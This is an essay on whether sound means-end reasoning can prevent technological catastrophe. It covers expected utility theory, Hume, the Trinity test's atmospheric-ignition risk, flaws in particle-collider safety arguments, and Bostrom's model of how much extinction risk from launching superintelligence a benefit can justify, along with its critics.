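# Whether Instrumental Rationality Alone Can Guard Against Technological Catastrophe

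## What instrumental rationality requires and what it leaves open

Instrumental rationality is choosing the means that best serve one's ends, whatever they are. A doctor who picks the right dose to cure a patient and a poisoner who picks the right dose to kill one are both instrumentally rational. Philosophers contrast this with substantive rationality, which is having ends that there is good reason to have, and they disagree about whether reason requires it. Sylvan writes in *The Eclipse of Instrumental Rationality* that it was once common to think practical rationality consists only of fitting means to ends.

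The distinction bears on how people should think about dangerous technology. Some weapons and experiments may carry a risk, perhaps a tiny one, of catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally irreversible loss of humanity's future. If sound reasoning about means were enough to avoid catastrophe, the remedy would be better information and calmer thinking. But people may be able to reason without error and still cause a catastrophe, in which case something else is needed. To tell which is true, one needs a fairly precise idea of what instrumental rationality involves.

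### Fitting means to ends

On the simplest account, instrumental rationality is a kind of coherence among a person's attitudes. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for her to stop buying cigarettes and spend less time around smokers, and irrational to take no steps. In a starker example from the philosopher John Broome, a man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the only way out is through the open window, yet he sits on the windowsill singing until the fire kills him. He has the facts right, but his intentions do not fit together. Kiesewetter and Worsnip, in *Structural Rationality*, see the same kind of fault in a person whose beliefs contradict one another.

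The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) defines this sort of incoherence narrowly. A person is incoherent if she intends an end, believes that she will achieve it only if she now intends a certain means, and does not intend that means. Someone who intends to go to Alaska and refuses to fly is not incoherent if she plans to go by sea. A new doctoral student who has formed no intention about her final paperwork is not incoherent either, since she can expect to form one when the time comes.

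The man on the windowsill could restore coherence either by climbing out or by giving up his intention to live. Raz (2005), in *The Myth of Instrumental Rationality*, observes that a person who fails to take the means to evil ends is irrational in the same way as a person who fails to take the means to worthy ones, though others may be glad of the first failure. Sylvan's example of instrumental reasoning is a person who intends to bring about peace, believes that disarmament would help, and so comes to intend disarmament. The reasoning would be equally good if the person intended conquest, believed that a bigger arsenal would help, and so came to intend to build one.

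Calling a choice instrumentally rational is limited praise, because a person can choose coherently and still have no good reason for what he does. As Raz points out, a would-be murderer cannot give himself a reason to poison his victim just by making the killing his goal.

### Expected utility

Means and ends in that simple form leave out uncertainty. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit does not know what the weather will do, and she has to set how much she wants the summit against how likely a storm is. Decision theorists handle such choices with expected utility. Utility is a number for how strongly an agent prefers an outcome, and it takes in everything the agent cares about. To find the expected utility of an act, one multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the results:

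EU(act) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

An agent who maximises expected utility picks the act with the highest total.

The utilities come from the agent's own preferences between gambles. Steele and Stefánsson's *Decision Theory* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2015) illustrates this with a choice of holidays. If you prefer Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, that ranking does not fix how far apart the three are in utility. To find out, you can consider a lottery with Cardiff and Amsterdam as its prizes, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until you are indifferent between the lottery and a trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of three quarters, Bangkok is three quarters of the way up your scale from Amsterdam to Cardiff. Its utility is 0.75 if Amsterdam is set at 0 and Cardiff at 1, or 4 if they are set at 1 and 5, and both sets of numbers describe your preferences equally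 well.

It is fair to ask why anyone should value a gamble by this particular sum. A mathematician and an economist, von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, gave the classic answer in 1944. They started from preferences and laid down four conditions, or axioms:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two options, preferring one or being indifferent.
- Transitivity: if she finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, she finds C at least as good as A.
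- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
- Independence: if she finds B at least as good as A, she still does when each comes mixed with the same chance of some third outcome.

Their theorem is that an agent's preferences over gambles meet all four axioms if and only if there are utilities such that she always ranks gambles by their expected utility. These utilities are unique except for the choice of a zero and a unit. The axioms have defenders and critics, including the French economist Maurice Allais, who produced a famous case against Independence. Even if the axioms are accepted, the theorem only derives utilities from preferences the agent already has, so nobody can learn from it what to want. Someone who prefers human extinction to a mild headache can satisfy every axiom, provided that the rest of her ranking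 is coherent. Steele and Stefánsson accordingly treat decision theory as a minimal account of rationality, which sets aside which desires are appropriate.

An agent who satisfies the continuity axiom will accept some chance of any outcome, even extinction, in return for a slight improvement on what she has, so long as the chance is small enough. Steele and Stefánsson remark that the many people who protest that they would never risk their lives for ten dollars would presumably cross a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill they had dropped. The axiom does not set how small the chance must be. It might be one in a hundred for one agent and one in a trillion for another, and both would be equally rational by this standard.

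Instrumental rationality also leaves partly open which probabilities an agent should use. Theorists often take the probabilities in the expected utility formula to be the agent's own degrees of confidence, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* also mentions objective chances and the degrees of confidence that the evidence warrants. If only the agent's own confidence counts, a minister who feels sure, on no evidence, that an experiment is safe can maximise expected utility by approving it, even if it destroys the world.

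### A gain of one per cent

People who discuss extinction risk in these terms sometimes speak of a 1% gain in utility, which can be mistaken for 1% more pleasure. The phrase has no meaning until someone sets the zero of the utility scale, because percentages depend on where zero is and the axioms do not specify it.

Suppose catastrophe has a utility of 0 and the world as it stands has a utility of 100, so that a 1% gain is an improvement to 101. If a gamble brings catastrophe with probability p and the improvement otherwise, its expected utility is 101 × (1 − p), which equals 100 when p is 1/101, or just under 1%. On this scale, calling something a 1% gain only means that the agent would accept a chance of catastrophe of up to about 1% to get it. If we had put catastrophe at 900 and the present at 1,000, the same improvement would be at 1,001, a gain of only 0.1%, but the agent would accept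 exactly the same risk.

A person would very likely refuse a 1% risk of ending the world for a life that was 1% better, but this shows only that the better life is not a 1% gain in utility for her. If the most she would risk for a nicer phone is a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, then the phone is worth to her about a billionth of the difference in utility between catastrophe and the present. That difference already includes whatever she feels about her grandchildren or about strangers in later centuries, so she cannot count those feelings again as a reason to refuse.

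The statistician Leonard Savage warned in 1954 against confusing utility in this sense with an older notion of utility in riskless situations, and the economist Kenneth Arrow had earlier described cardinal utility under certainty as "a meaningless concept". Both remarks appear in *Expected utility* (2002). We also can't compare one person's 1% with another's without further assumptions. Two people who rank the three holidays identically may differ enormously in how much the holidays matter to them.

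### Hume's finger and the two senses of "selfish"

The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume gave the best-known statement of how little reason settles about ends. He wrote in his *Treatise of Human Nature* that he could prefer "the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of my finger" without going against reason.

Hume was making a claim about what reason is, not recommending the preference or denying that it would be monstrous. He held that reason is the discovery of truth and falsehood. Beliefs can be false because they represent the world, but passions represent nothing, so in his view they cannot be false or contrary to reason. He allowed that we may call a passion unreasonable in two cases, when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist and when we choose means that will not achieve our end because we have misjudged causes and effects. He thought that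 even then the fault, strictly speaking, lies in the belief.

Hume's view is in one way more extreme than the modern theory. The man on the windowsill has no false beliefs, so Hume cannot call him irrational, and some scholars read Hume as a sceptic about practical reason altogether. His view of ends, though, is much the same as decision theory's. Others have held that reason requires more. Kant held that it commands obedience to the moral law, and Derek Parfit argued that some bare preferences are irrational, such as that of a man who cares about his future pains except those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, a paper about the motives of artificial agents, takes no side on Parfit's verdict but notes that the man could still have impeccable instrumental rationality. If so, even an agent who fails by Parfit's standard may plan very effectively, and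 we should worry about effective planning when an agent has access to dangerous technology.

Right after the finger example, Hume gives one that is quoted less often, saying it is no more contrary to reason for him to choose his own total ruin to spare a complete stranger the least uneasiness. The two examples help clarify the word "selfish", which often confuses this discussion. Every agent is selfish in the sense that the ends she acts on are her own, but many people are not selfish in the ordinary sense of caring only about themselves. A woman who gives a kidney to a stranger pursues her own end, which is the stranger's health. Steele and Stefánsson blame the prevalence of selfish preferences in economic models for the common idea that utility must leave ethics out.

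A person can maximise her own expected utility whether or not she cares about posterity. Even unselfishness does not guarantee safety, because someone who wants above all to free others from a tyranny may accept a risk of extinction that a comfortable egoist would refuse.

### Three routes to catastrophe

An instrumentally rational agent may bring about a catastrophe because she wants it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on instrumental rationality describes a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war, and who knows that the war will start if and only if he presses a certain button. Suppose the war would kill everyone. Pressing the button would fit the rest of his attitudes perfectly, and holding back would be incoherent.

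An instrumentally rational agent may accept a risk of catastrophe for the sake of something else. For example, the director of a laboratory might approve work on an engineered virus because she expects it to yield a vaccine. She puts the chance that the virus will escape and end human life at one in ten million. She would be horrified if that happened, but she has compared the expected utilities and judges the vaccine to be worth the risk.

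Several agents may also together produce a catastrophe that none of them wants. For example, two rival governments may each build nuclear weapons because each judges itself safer armed than unarmed, whatever the other does. Together they create the means to destroy both countries and perhaps everyone else. In *The Fate of the Earth*, Schell (1982) wrote that people made these bombs as weapons for war, but he called them "a nemesis of all human intentions, actions, and hopes".

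The routes can overlap, since a government in an arms race also accepts a risk, but they are worth distinguishing because they call for different remedies. The madman would need different ends. The director's ends are decent, so an argument with her would be about how much weight the loss of humanity deserves, or whether any benefit could justify risking it. Even if the two governments had excellent ends and estimated every risk correctly, they would still need some way to bind each other.

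Plain error is different. A woman who wants a gin and tonic pours from a bottle of petrol that she believes is gin. Her attitudes cohere, and once she learns what is in the bottle she will put it down without needing to change any of her desires. Better information would correct her mistake. The man on the windowsill already has the facts but fails to act on them, so he needs to think more clearly. Some technological disasters would result from mistakes like these, though it can be hard to tell from the outside which ones do. Suppose a committee approves a test believing the risk of disaster is one in a billion, when the evidence supported one in a thousand, and the disaster happens. The committee made a mistake, but if its members would have approved the test even with the right figure, that mistake doesn't explain the disaster.

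## The Trinity test and the argument from small accepted risks

The laboratory director who approves work on a dangerous virus takes one gamble. If people like her keep taking such gambles, one of them will presumably go wrong in the end, which suggests that a society of careful reasoners would sooner or later wipe itself out. The standard illustration is the Trinity test, the first explosion of an atomic bomb, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945. The argument runs like this:

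1. The scientists who built the bomb thought there was a tiny chance, about three in a million, that it would set the atmosphere on fire and end life on Earth. They also thought that without the bomb they faced a much larger chance of dying in the war or living under enemy rule.
2. Going ahead served their ends. A scientist with thirty years left loses them whether the air burns or an enemy kills him, so he should pick the course that makes losing them less likely.
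3. Such choices recur, perhaps once a century, because new technology keeps offering someone an advantage before anyone has a defence against it.
4. A small chance, taken again and again without end, becomes a near certainty.
5. So life ends, although nobody along the way reasoned badly.

Step 2 is based only on the scientist's own remaining years, but most people care about more than that. Suppose the bomb lowers his chance of death or conquest by one percentage point. He should then accept a three-in-a-million chance of extinction unless he thinks extinction is more than about 3,300 times as bad as his own death or conquest. Someone who values every other life as much as his own will think extinction is far worse than that, but he must also count everyone the war would kill or enslave. The step therefore holds for many possible decision-makers, though not all, and the argument works as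 long as one of those many is in charge every so often.

### Where "three in a million" comes from

In *Great Mambo Chicken and the Transhuman Condition*, the science writer Ed Regis reports that the physicist Edward Teller had thought about the danger and that some of the bomb makers calculated the odds at three in a million. The number seems to go back to a 1959 magazine article in which the novelist Pearl Buck described an interview with Arthur Compton, one of the leaders of the bomb project. Philip Ball recounts in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* that, according to Buck, Compton would let the project proceed only if calculations put the chance below three in a million, and the scientists' estimate was below that limit.

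Later accounts give different odds. Horgan, in *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, puts Compton's odds at slightly less than one in three million, nine times smaller than the earlier figure. The historian James Hershberg says 3 in 10 million in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Enormous Uncertainties*.

The scare began in 1942, when Teller asked a small group of physicists in Berkeley what an atomic bomb would do to the air. Its heat might make nitrogen nuclei fuse, and the energy released might make more nuclei fuse, until the whole atmosphere had burned. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the Los Alamos laboratory, was alarmed enough to go and tell Compton. Hans Bethe, who later led the theorists at Los Alamos, told Horgan in 1991 that he had worked on the problem and found the reaction incredibly unlikely, and that Teller and Oppenheimer soon agreed. Bethe said that Compton never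 saw the calculations and kept worrying.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin set out the full argument in a 1946 Los Alamos report, LA-602. The report came a year after the test, so the scientists at Trinity must have relied on earlier versions of the work. The three physicists compared the rate at which hot air gains energy from the fusion of its nitrogen nuclei with the rate at which it loses energy through radiation from its electrons. A fire can spread only if the gain exceeds the loss. Where they were unsure of a quantity, they chose a value that made fire more likely. Even so, they concluded in their abstract, which Inside Science reprints in *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that the losses "always overcompensate the gains".

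The historian Alex Wellerstein describes the narrowest margin in a note that Horgan (2023) prints in full in *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis*. At one "dangerous temperature", the loss is only about 1.6 times the gain, which the physicists found a little uncomfortable. But that temperature is tens of billions of degrees, and no weapon they had in mind could have heated the air that much.

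LA-602 does not convert its ratio of 1.6 into a probability. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the physicist Kent (2003) finds nothing in the report that resembles a risk estimate and cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced the figure of three in a million. When Kent asked Bethe about the figure through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe thought it far too large and suggested that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head". As far as the record shows, nobody ever calculated the probability that the bomb would ignite the atmosphere.

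The three-in-a-million figure might still reflect how much risk Compton was willing to take. Kent notes that Compton apparently never corrected Buck, although her article portrayed him as gambling with the future of humanity, and infers that he did regard three in a million as roughly the limit. But according to Nautilus, many of the quotations in Buck's article repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word, so it is unclear how much of an interview took place. Any limit above zero is also hard to reconcile with Compton's most famous line in the article, that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to run the chance of ending mankind.

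Step 1 of the argument therefore looks historically doubtful. Bethe told Horgan that he was completely certain the air would not burn, and that his only worry on the day was whether a component he had helped design would work. If so, he did not knowingly accept a risk of igniting the atmosphere. Wellerstein suspects that by 1991 Bethe was tired of the subject and was playing down the concern of 1945. He also points out that Teller had another group redo the calculation in 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, and that the group reached essentially the same conclusion.

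The stakes also differed from those in step 1. By July 1945 Germany had surrendered and Japan was in no position to occupy the United States, so the bomb offered a shorter war with fewer dead. Gambling for this smaller prize would make matters worse only if the people involved believed they were gambling. Trinity is probably best treated as a hypothetical case. If the odds and stakes had been as step 1 describes them, many instrumentally rational people would have gone ahead. But step 3 depends on how often such choices come up, which a hypothetical case can't show.

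### How long life would last

Let p be the hazard rate, here the probability of catastrophe in a given century if it has not happened before. For catastrophe to come in exactly the nth century, humanity must survive n − 1 centuries and fail in the next, which has a probability of p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹. The average waiting time, in centuries, is the sum of each n multiplied by its probability:

1 × p + 2 × p(1 − p) + 3 × p(1 − p)² + … = 1/p

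Expected survival is therefore 100/p years. If p is three in a million, that is 33.3 million years, around a hundred times as long as our species has existed. Actual survival times could vary widely around this average, with a 97% chance of lasting a million years and about a 5% chance of lasting 100 million.

Few people would be alarmed by a figure of 33 million years, but the argument becomes more worrying if change accelerates, because dangerous choices may then come more often. Suppose the pace of events doubles every century. After t centuries, the amount of history that has passed, measured in centuries at today's pace, is (2ᵗ − 1)/ln 2. This reaches 333,000 when t is about 17.8, so 33.3 million years' worth of gambles would fit into about 1,800 calendar years. If the pace doubled every two years, as some enthusiasts for accelerating technology have supposed, they would fit into less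 than fifty.

Under these assumptions, the size of each risk hardly matters. Making every gamble a thousand times safer allows only ten more doublings, or about a thousand years at one doubling per century.

But these assumptions imply that by the end of those 1,800 years, a century's worth of decisions about dangerous technology would be made every four hours. No government could deliberate at that speed, so a defender of the argument would have to suppose that the decision-makers, or whatever had replaced them, had sped up as well. Exponential growth usually reaches some limit, and the argument does not show that this growth would continue for eighteen doublings. Without acceleration, the timescale returns to tens of millions of years.

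### Ways out

A pessimist who accepts the argument needs to explain why humanity could not escape by spreading through space, which looks like the most obvious way out. If two settlements each face an independent risk of three in a million in a century, the chance that both perish in the same century is about nine in a trillion. The pessimist replies that the risks would not be independent, since a disease could travel between planets and an attack on one could provoke retaliation against another. He adds that future weapons might destroy whole solar systems, and that settlers cannot flee faster than light, while the pace of events has no such limit. The point about independence is good. The solar-system weapons are speculation, since nobody knows how to make the Sun explode, and the distances between stars are a formidable protection. The point about light again assumes that the pace of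 events will accelerate endlessly.

The risk that remains once a defence is in place depends on how likely an attack is as well as how often the defence fails. If an attack that could end life has a chance of three in a million, a defence that fails one time in three reduces the risk to one in a million. The pessimist confuses this remaining risk with the defence's failure rate. He doubts that technology could stabilise with defences that always work, because he thinks safety requires a risk below one in a million per century and he knows of no defence that fails so rarely.

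An end to conflict would help, but many people expected lasting peace shortly before the First World War. The pessimist also argues that groups which avoid conflict lose out to groups which don't. This argument is too hasty, because groups can compete without trying to kill each other. His claim that people take such risks even without conflict is stronger. People accept some risk from a warming climate to live comfortably, and they fund physics that might one day make terrible weapons possible, partly because it also brings better phones.

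People who lived for a million years would not necessarily be more careful. They would have more to lose, but they would also have longer to enjoy whatever a gamble won for them. If the winnings last as long as they do, the possible loss and the possible gain grow in proportion, and the longer life makes no difference to the choice. They might also discount the distant future.

The pessimist is more hopeful about a change in utility functions. If those in charge cared enough about the far future, they would not think any military or commercial advantage worth the risk. But he can't see what would cause this change, and he expects evolution to favour agents who put themselves first. However, evolution favours leaving descendants, and it has produced parents who make sacrifices for their children. A harder problem is that an agent can't adopt new ends for the sake of a safer world unless she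 already cares enough about one. Finally, a single world power could forbid the gambles, but it would be hard to undo, and even the pessimist would rather delay creating it.

The arithmetic is also open to challenge, because 100/p is correct only if p stays constant forever. If the hazard rate starts at three in a million and halves each century, the total risk over all future time is only about six in a million. If the rate falls more slowly, to half its initial value in the second century, a third in the third, and so on, catastrophe is still mathematically certain eventually, but the odds would take more than 10¹⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ centuries to reach fifty-fifty. To argue that catastrophe will come within any period worth worrying about, the pessimist needs a hazard rate that stays high or rises.

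The number of technologies that can end life may also be limited. If there are a hundred, and each carries a single risk of three in a million before people learn to control it, the total risk is about 3 in 10,000. The pessimist can object that some devices, such as nuclear weapons, stay dangerous long after their invention. But whether nature allows an endless supply of new dangerous technologies is a single fact about the world, which chance does not decide again each century. Anyone who thinks there is a one-in-ten probability that the list is short and that people will eventually control everything on it can't also hold that technology is certain to destroy us.

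Refusing a risk can also be dangerous. Suppose an experiment carries a three-in-a-million chance of catastrophe, but its results would halve another danger that stands at ten in a million per century. Someone who cared only about human survival would run the experiment, since it would reduce the other danger by five in a million in the first century alone. We can't find the hazard rate just by adding up the risks people accept, because accepting some of them lowers it.

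Moreover, most gambles don't stake everything. A cautious agent can usually test a device at small scale, or far from anything it might spread to, and will generally prefer to if she has a long future to protect. The pessimist agrees, and says this is why he assumed one all-or-nothing gamble a century rather than one a day. But that rate is a guess. At one gamble every thousand years, expected survival rises to 333 million years. If the gambles never stop and never get safer, though, this only postpones the end, and step 4 still holds.

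### When the safety calculation is wrong

All these sums take the risk of each gamble as known. In practice it comes from an argument that somebody has made, and the argument may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, work out what follows. Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A report that puts the risk at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the probability of catastrophe if its own argument is sound. The probability we want is

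P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

Suppose the argument has only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the chance of catastrophe is also only one in a thousand. The second term is then one in a million. The overall risk is a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

One in a thousand is not an especially pessimistic estimate of the chance of error. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers if every paper received the scrutiny given to those in leading journals. Physicists may do better, but they also make mistakes when the stakes are high. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but their model left out a reaction involving lithium-7. The actual yield was 15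 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

Particle colliders have provided the main test of this reasoning. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York, some people feared that it might create a "strangelet", a hypothetical clump of matter that would convert the Earth into more of itself. Dar and colleagues used the observed rate of exploding stars to bound the risk over ten years at one in 50 million. Popular accounts have since attached this figure to a different collider. Kent objects that the figure is an upper limit on the risk, not an estimate, and that with six billion people alive it allows for 120 expected deaths. Dar and colleagues also claimed that their result made it safe to run the machine for 500 million years, but over that period their bound is consistent with a high probability of destroying the Earth.

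A separate review by Busza and colleagues made a worse error. Its first version said that bounds as weak as one in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error", a phrase the reviewers dropped after Kent criticized it. Both reviews also had a subtler flaw. They appealed to the survival of bodies such as the Moon and the stars under natural bombardment, but even if planets were prone to destruction, any observers would find themselves on one that had survived. Ord and colleagues report that RHIC had been running for five years before Tegmark and Bostrom noticed this gap in 2005. Their corrected bound of less than one in a trillion per year was reassuring, but RHIC had been started on the basis of a flawed argument.

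The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), near Geneva, prompted similar fears about microscopic black holes. In *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008) base their case for its safety mainly on cosmic rays, which have been striking the Earth and the stars for billions of years with more energy than the collider can produce. They estimate that these collisions are already equivalent to about 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth, a billion on the Sun and 10³¹ in the visible universe.

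The figure 10³¹ is a count of natural experiments, and one can't simply invert it to get a risk of one in 10³¹, because cosmic-ray and collider collisions differ. A particle created by a cosmic ray usually moves fast and may fly straight through the Earth, while one created in a collider may be slow enough to stay. Ellis and colleagues therefore also argue that black holes should evaporate almost at once, that stable ones with an electric charge would have stopped inside the Earth and the Sun long ago, and that dense stars would have trapped even neutral ones and would not have survived if these black holes were dangerous.

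According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), physicists have published no odds for a black-hole disaster at the LHC, although Michelangelo Mangano, a member of the safety group, gave a figure of less than one in 10⁴⁰ in a talk. No human argument is reliable enough to support a number like that. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) points out that CERN's defence changed from relying on evaporation in its 2003 safety report to relying on cosmic rays in its 2008 report. Dimopoulos and Landsberg had already suggested in 2001 that physicists could use any black holes formed in particle accelerators to test the theory that black holes evaporate, which made it awkward to assume evaporation.

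A change of argument can be an improvement. Giddings and Mangano, whose technical paper underlies the 2008 review, gave several lines of defence, so that if one fails another may still hold. Ord and colleagues praise this but think it insufficient. They calculate that if society would tolerate at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC, and the safety argument has a one-in-10,000 chance of serious error, then the chance of disaster given an error must be below 0.15%. They think it would be bold to assume this without a substantive argument.

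One can at least begin such an argument. Even if the safety case were flawed, a disaster would require the collider to produce a black hole, which Einstein's theory of gravity rules out at these energies, and the black hole would have to last, stay in the Earth and grow quickly. An estimate well below 0.15% does not seem reckless, though any exact number would be a guess. People who suspect a mistake in a safety report sometimes confuse the chance of the mistake with the chance of the disaster, and the formula shows why that is wrong.

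The formula also offers a way to interpret Compton's number, which no calculation supported. Bethe said that igniting the atmosphere was simply impossible, which amounts to saying that P(X | A) is zero. Suppose a scientist in 1945 agreed, but allowed one chance in a thousand that the reasoning was unsound and three in a thousand that the air would burn if it was unsound. Her overall estimate would be three in a million. She might well have chosen a lower figure, since the physicists had made assumptions that favoured ignition wherever they were unsure and still found a net loss of energy. But she could not reasonably have put the risk at zero, and better physics could have reduced it without eliminating it. To decide whether to go ahead, she would still have had to ask how bad the end of humanity would be compared with a longer war.

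## How much extinction risk a benefit can justify

The earlier calculation for a 1% gain in utility works for a gain of any size. Let extinction have a utility of 0, the world as it is 1, and the world after a successful gamble k. If the probability of extinction is x, the gamble is worth taking when (1 − x)k exceeds 1, which means when

x < 1 − 1/k

The right-hand side is the break-even risk. For the 1% gain, where k = 1.01, it is 0.99%. It rises to 50% if success is twice as good as the status quo, and to 90% if success is ten times as good.

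When k is a utility, the formula only restates which gambles the agent would take. It becomes informative when someone measures k in other units, such as years of life or dollars, and treats the result as a utility. Recent work on artificial intelligence does this, and its estimates of the extinction risk a benefit can justify range from about 2% to 97%.

The formula assumes that the agent knows the odds, that she must choose now or never, and that nothing lies between full success and extinction. The assumption that matters most is the zero. Someone who counts only her own future years, and puts extinction at 0, is assuming that extinction costs her no more than her own death would. Suppose she also cares about something that extinction would end and success would not improve, such as the bare fact that humanity continues, and that she would mind losing it L times as much as losing her own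 remaining prospects. Extinction then has a utility of −L, and the break-even risk is

(k − 1)/(k + L)

With k = 2 and L = 0 this is 50%, as before. With L = 98 it is 1%, and with L at about a million it is one in a million.

Caring about other living people does not by itself lower the break-even risk. If they would all share the benefit, the possible gain grows along with the possible loss, so the break-even risk is still 1 − 1/k.

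### Forty years against 1,400

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) applies the formula to years of life. He supposes that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, could bring medicine that stops ageing. He takes a person-affecting stance, by which he means considering only the interests of people who already exist, and leaves later generations for other work.

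The average person alive today has about 40 years left, since world life expectancy is roughly 73 and the median age is a little over 30. A healthy twenty-year-old in a rich country has about a 0.07% chance of dying in a given year. If everyone's risk stayed at that level permanently, life expectancy would be 1/0.0007, or about 1,400 years. That is 35 times the current 40 years (k = 35), so launching superintelligence immediately would lengthen the average life as long as the risk that it kills everyone is below 97%.

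Bostrom stresses that refusing the gamble is not safe either. About 170,000 people die every day, and everyone now living will die within decades if nothing changes. He therefore compares the gamble to a dangerous operation for a patient with severe heart disease, rather than to Russian roulette. This comparison is fair for each individual but not for humanity as a whole, because when people die of old age, others carry on after them.

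The break-even risk would be high even if people lived far less than 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the 40, the break-even risk would be 33%, or 67% if life afterwards were also twice as good. Bostrom counts only deaths as risk, so a superintelligence that permanently took control of the world but left everyone alive would not count against the gamble.

The 97% figure depends on valuing the thousandth year of life as much as the tenth. Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, and in a later model he gives extra years diminishing value, at a rate taken from health economics. The rate is mild, and on its own it would lower the break-even risk only to about 93%. A more cautious person might accept at most a 10% risk of death to double her remaining life. If she felt the same about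 each doubling, she would accept a risk of about 42% to go from 40 years to 1,400, which is just over five doublings. The acceptable risk falls to a few per cent only if she places very little value on extra years beyond a normal lifespan, or cares about more than her own years.

Pure time preference makes a larger difference. At 3% a year, the 40 years count as only 18 and the 1,400 as 33. Success is then only 1.8 times as good as the status quo, so the break-even risk is 44%.

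### The option of waiting

People can often make a gamble safer by postponing it. In Bostrom's next model, safety research reduces the risk at a steady rate r while people go on dying at the present rate m₀, which is 1/40 a year. After a successful launch the death rate falls to m₁, or 1/1,400. Expected years of life are then highest if the launch comes as soon as the risk has fallen to

(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r)

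Each year of waiting exposes the average person to about a 2.5% chance of dying before the launch, but it also reduces their chance of dying in the launch. As the launch risk shrinks, another year of research can remove less of it, and at some point waiting is no longer worthwhile.

Suppose the risk starts at 50%. If research removes a tenth of the remaining risk every year, the best time to launch is after 9.4 years, when the risk has fallen to about 19%. If research removes half of the remaining risk every year, the best time is after 3.9 years, when the risk is about 3%. If it removes only 1% of the remaining risk every year, the threshold for launching is 69%, so someone facing a 50% risk should launch immediately. In this model, very long waits make sense only when the initial risk is very high and research reduces it slowly, but still fast enough to make waiting worthwhile.

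Pure time preference can make the best launch date earlier or later. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* includes a case in which the initial risk is 50% and research removes a tenth of the risk each year. If life after the launch is longer but no better, raising the discount rate from 1.5% to 5% lengthens the best delay from 10.4 to 12.5 years, because an impatient person cares less about the extra centuries, which are far off. If life after the launch is also twice as good, the same change shortens the best delay from 7.7 to 5.7 years, because the improvement would begin on the day of the launch and an impatient person wants it sooner.

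Bostrom also considers the possibility that research goes fastest just after a system is built, when people can test it directly. It can then be best to build the system quickly and pause for some months, or a few years, before releasing it for general use. If tests can reveal how dangerous the system is, it is better to let the release date depend on their results than to fix it in advance. He warns that pauses could backfire, for example by driving the work into secret military programmes or by becoming a permanent ban.

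If the research works, the best delay in the model gets shorter each year, even if people always have 40 years left on average. A delay of three years today will not still be three years next year, because the best launch comes at a fixed level of risk and each year of progress brings that level closer. Bostrom does acknowledge that in practice, people who keep finding today too soon may put off the launch indefinitely.

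### What the living care about

The mathematician Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects first to counting only people alive today. He suspects, without survey evidence, that an average person would reject even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. If he is right, her k for a life of 1,000 years is below 1.01, perhaps because she does not want such a life very much, or because the end of humanity would be far worse for her than her own death.

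Other critics have also pointed out, in response to Bostrom's subtitle, which promises considerations for existing people, that existing people care about what happens after they die. If everyone became infertile but lived out a happy life, a politician would almost certainly call it a disaster. Bostrom answered that voters and governments do little for distant generations, and that their conduct is closer to a policy of benefiting present citizens than to perfect neutrality between present and future people. He is probably right, but the critics never claimed perfect neutrality. Even a modest concern for humanity's continuation makes L positive in the formula, while Bostrom's calculation sets it at zero.

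Concern for humanity's survival also changes the best date to launch AI. Suppose an agent cares only about whether humanity survives, and puts the yearly risk of extinction from causes other than AI at 0.1%. Deaths from old age then give her no reason to launch sooner. If the AI risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, she should wait about 38 years, until it is below 1%. Bostrom's average person, who agrees with her about every probability, would launch after 9.4 years, at a risk of 19%.

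Another objection to Bostrom's simple model involves two offers. The first gives a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. Under the second, 97% of people certainly die and the other 3% live for 1,400 years. If the survivors are chosen at random, each person's prospects are the same under both offers, and the two are equally good in the model. Almost everyone would find the second offer monstrous. Yet anyone who cares about humanity's future has a reason to think the first is worse, because the second is certain to leave people who can have children and rebuild.

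Bostrom replied that his simple model shows only that, on its stated assumptions, launching would raise life expectancy at any risk up to about 97%. He did not mean it to show that such a risk is acceptable, and it leaves out much that matters, including how benefits are distributed. He added that killing a random part of the population may differ morally from letting technology advance, even if the expected results are the same, and that the second offer leaves some people with vastly more life than others.

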